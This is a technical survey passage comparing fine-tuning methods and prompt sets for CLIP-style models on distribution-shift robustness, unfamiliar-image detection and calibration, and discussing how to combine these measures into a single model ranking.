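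With α = 0.5, WiSE-FT improved accuracy under the five ImageNet shifts by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite and wildlife images, it gained 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most 0.3 points on the reference data. The method needs a usable model at both ends of the path, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) adapts it to encoders trained without text by using a model with a newly trained classifier as the starting point.

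LP-FT, short for linear probing then fine-tuning, changes the order of training:

1. Freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on top of it.
2. Unfreeze the encoder and train both.

A classifier with random weights makes large errors at first, and training would correct them partly by altering the encoder. This can damage features useful for images outside the fine-tuning set. After step 1 the errors are smaller, so the encoder changes less. CLIP can also start with a classifier made from its class prompts, which should avoid much of this problem.

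LP-FT raised the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model from 68.3% to 81.7%, according to *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*. Accuracy on sketches stayed at 48%, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 77.6% to 72.9%.

### Fine-tuning beyond accuracy

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four of OpenAI's CLIP models with seven methods. FLYP is the contrastive fine-tuning that preserved shape bias. MaPLe learns prompts for both encoders, and PromptSRC also keeps the outputs close to the original model's. They report directions of change rather than exact figures:

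| Method | Visual factors | Detecting unfamiliar images | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | Better on pattern, worse on "larger" | Better | Worse, still overconfident after temperature scaling |
| WiSE-FT | Slightly worse on "larger" | Better | Slightly worse, recovers after temperature scaling |
| LP-FT | Maintained on several factors | Better, even for its accuracy | Slightly worse, recovers after temperature scaling |
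| CoOp | Unchanged | Not described | Maintained |
| Tip-Adapter | Better on pattern, worse on "larger" | Not described | Maintained |
| PromptSRC | Unchanged | Better | Maintained |

They describe no separate result for MaPLe. The table gives some reason to prefer PromptSRC if the model won't be recalibrated, and LP-FT or WiSE-FT if it will. However, in tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, CoOp's calibration was much worse on new classes.

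Fine-tuning data also affect how well a model detects unfamiliar images. Some CLIP models became worse at this after fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models first fine-tuned on a larger ImageNet subset with about 12,000 classes detected unfamiliar images better on every test set, although their accuracy and calibration hardly improved. Learning to tell more classes apart may help an encoder keep features that the 1,000 classes don't require.

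### Prompt sets

Changing the prompts costs almost nothing, but it also changes little. For the seven prompt sets from their detection tests, Tu and colleagues also measured accuracy and calibration. These are results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, in percent:

| Prompt set | Accuracy | FPR@95 | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 57 | 55 | 5 | 6 |
| 80 templates | 59 | 57 | 5 | 6 |
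| CuPL, written by GPT-3 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| VDT, written by GPT-4 | 59 | 54 | 7 | 6 |
| MPVR, written by GPT-4 | 60 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| MPVR, written by Mistral | 60 | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| REAL, written by GPT-4 | 58 | 63 | 6 | 6 |

Tu and colleagues' table does not support their claims that prompts from language models consistently improve accuracy and that a single prompt improves calibration. VDT matches the accuracy of the 80 templates and REAL is a point lower, while with a ResNet-50 both are a point lower. The single prompt has the same ECE as the 80 templates for both encoders. CuPL is the best choice here because it raises accuracy by one point and lowers FPR@95 by three, although it also raises ECE by one point before temperature scaling.

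Learned prompts have little effect on robustness. Wang and colleagues searched automatically for words that lower CLIP's classification loss. For the ViT-B/16, these words raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.9% to 69.5% but lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.8% to 76.8%. Tu and colleagues also found that prompts left robustness to visual factors almost unchanged, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that prompts aren't the source of CLIP's robustness.

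### Combining the measures into one ranking

A user who has to pick one model may want a single score. The simplest is an average, with ECE subtracted from 100 so that higher is better on every measure. Here are three of the models above, with ECE taken after temperature scaling:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | 100 − ECE | 3D corruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72 | 88 | 95 | 46 | 75.3 |
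| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75 | 91 | 96 | 46 | 77.0 |
| ViTamin-L | 79 | 89 | 83 | 53 | 76.0 |

The average ranks SigLIP first, ViTamin second and CLIP third. It gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of ECE, which few users would choose. If 3D corruption counts double, as it might for a vehicle camera, ViTamin moves ahead of SigLIP (71.4 to 70.8).

If the measures aren't weighted, one model ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. SigLIP ranks above CLIP because they tie on 3D corruption and SigLIP leads on the rest. ViTamin can't be ranked against either of them because it is more accurate but worse calibrated. The average places ViTamin between the other two, which hides this trade-off.

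Even a comparison without weights depends on which measures are chosen. With ECE taken before temperature scaling, CLIP is one point better than SigLIP, so none of the three models beats another on every measure. Doubtful figures can also change the result. If ViTamin's high ECE is a scaling mistake and the true value is 5%, ViTamin's average rises to 79, the highest of the three, and it beats CLIP even without weights.

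Sometimes one model does at least as well as another however a user weights the measures. For example, the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B ties with SigLIP on AUROC and on ECE, both before and after temperature scaling, and leads on accuracy (78% to 75%), FPR@95 (39% to 40%) and 3D corruption (50% to 46%).
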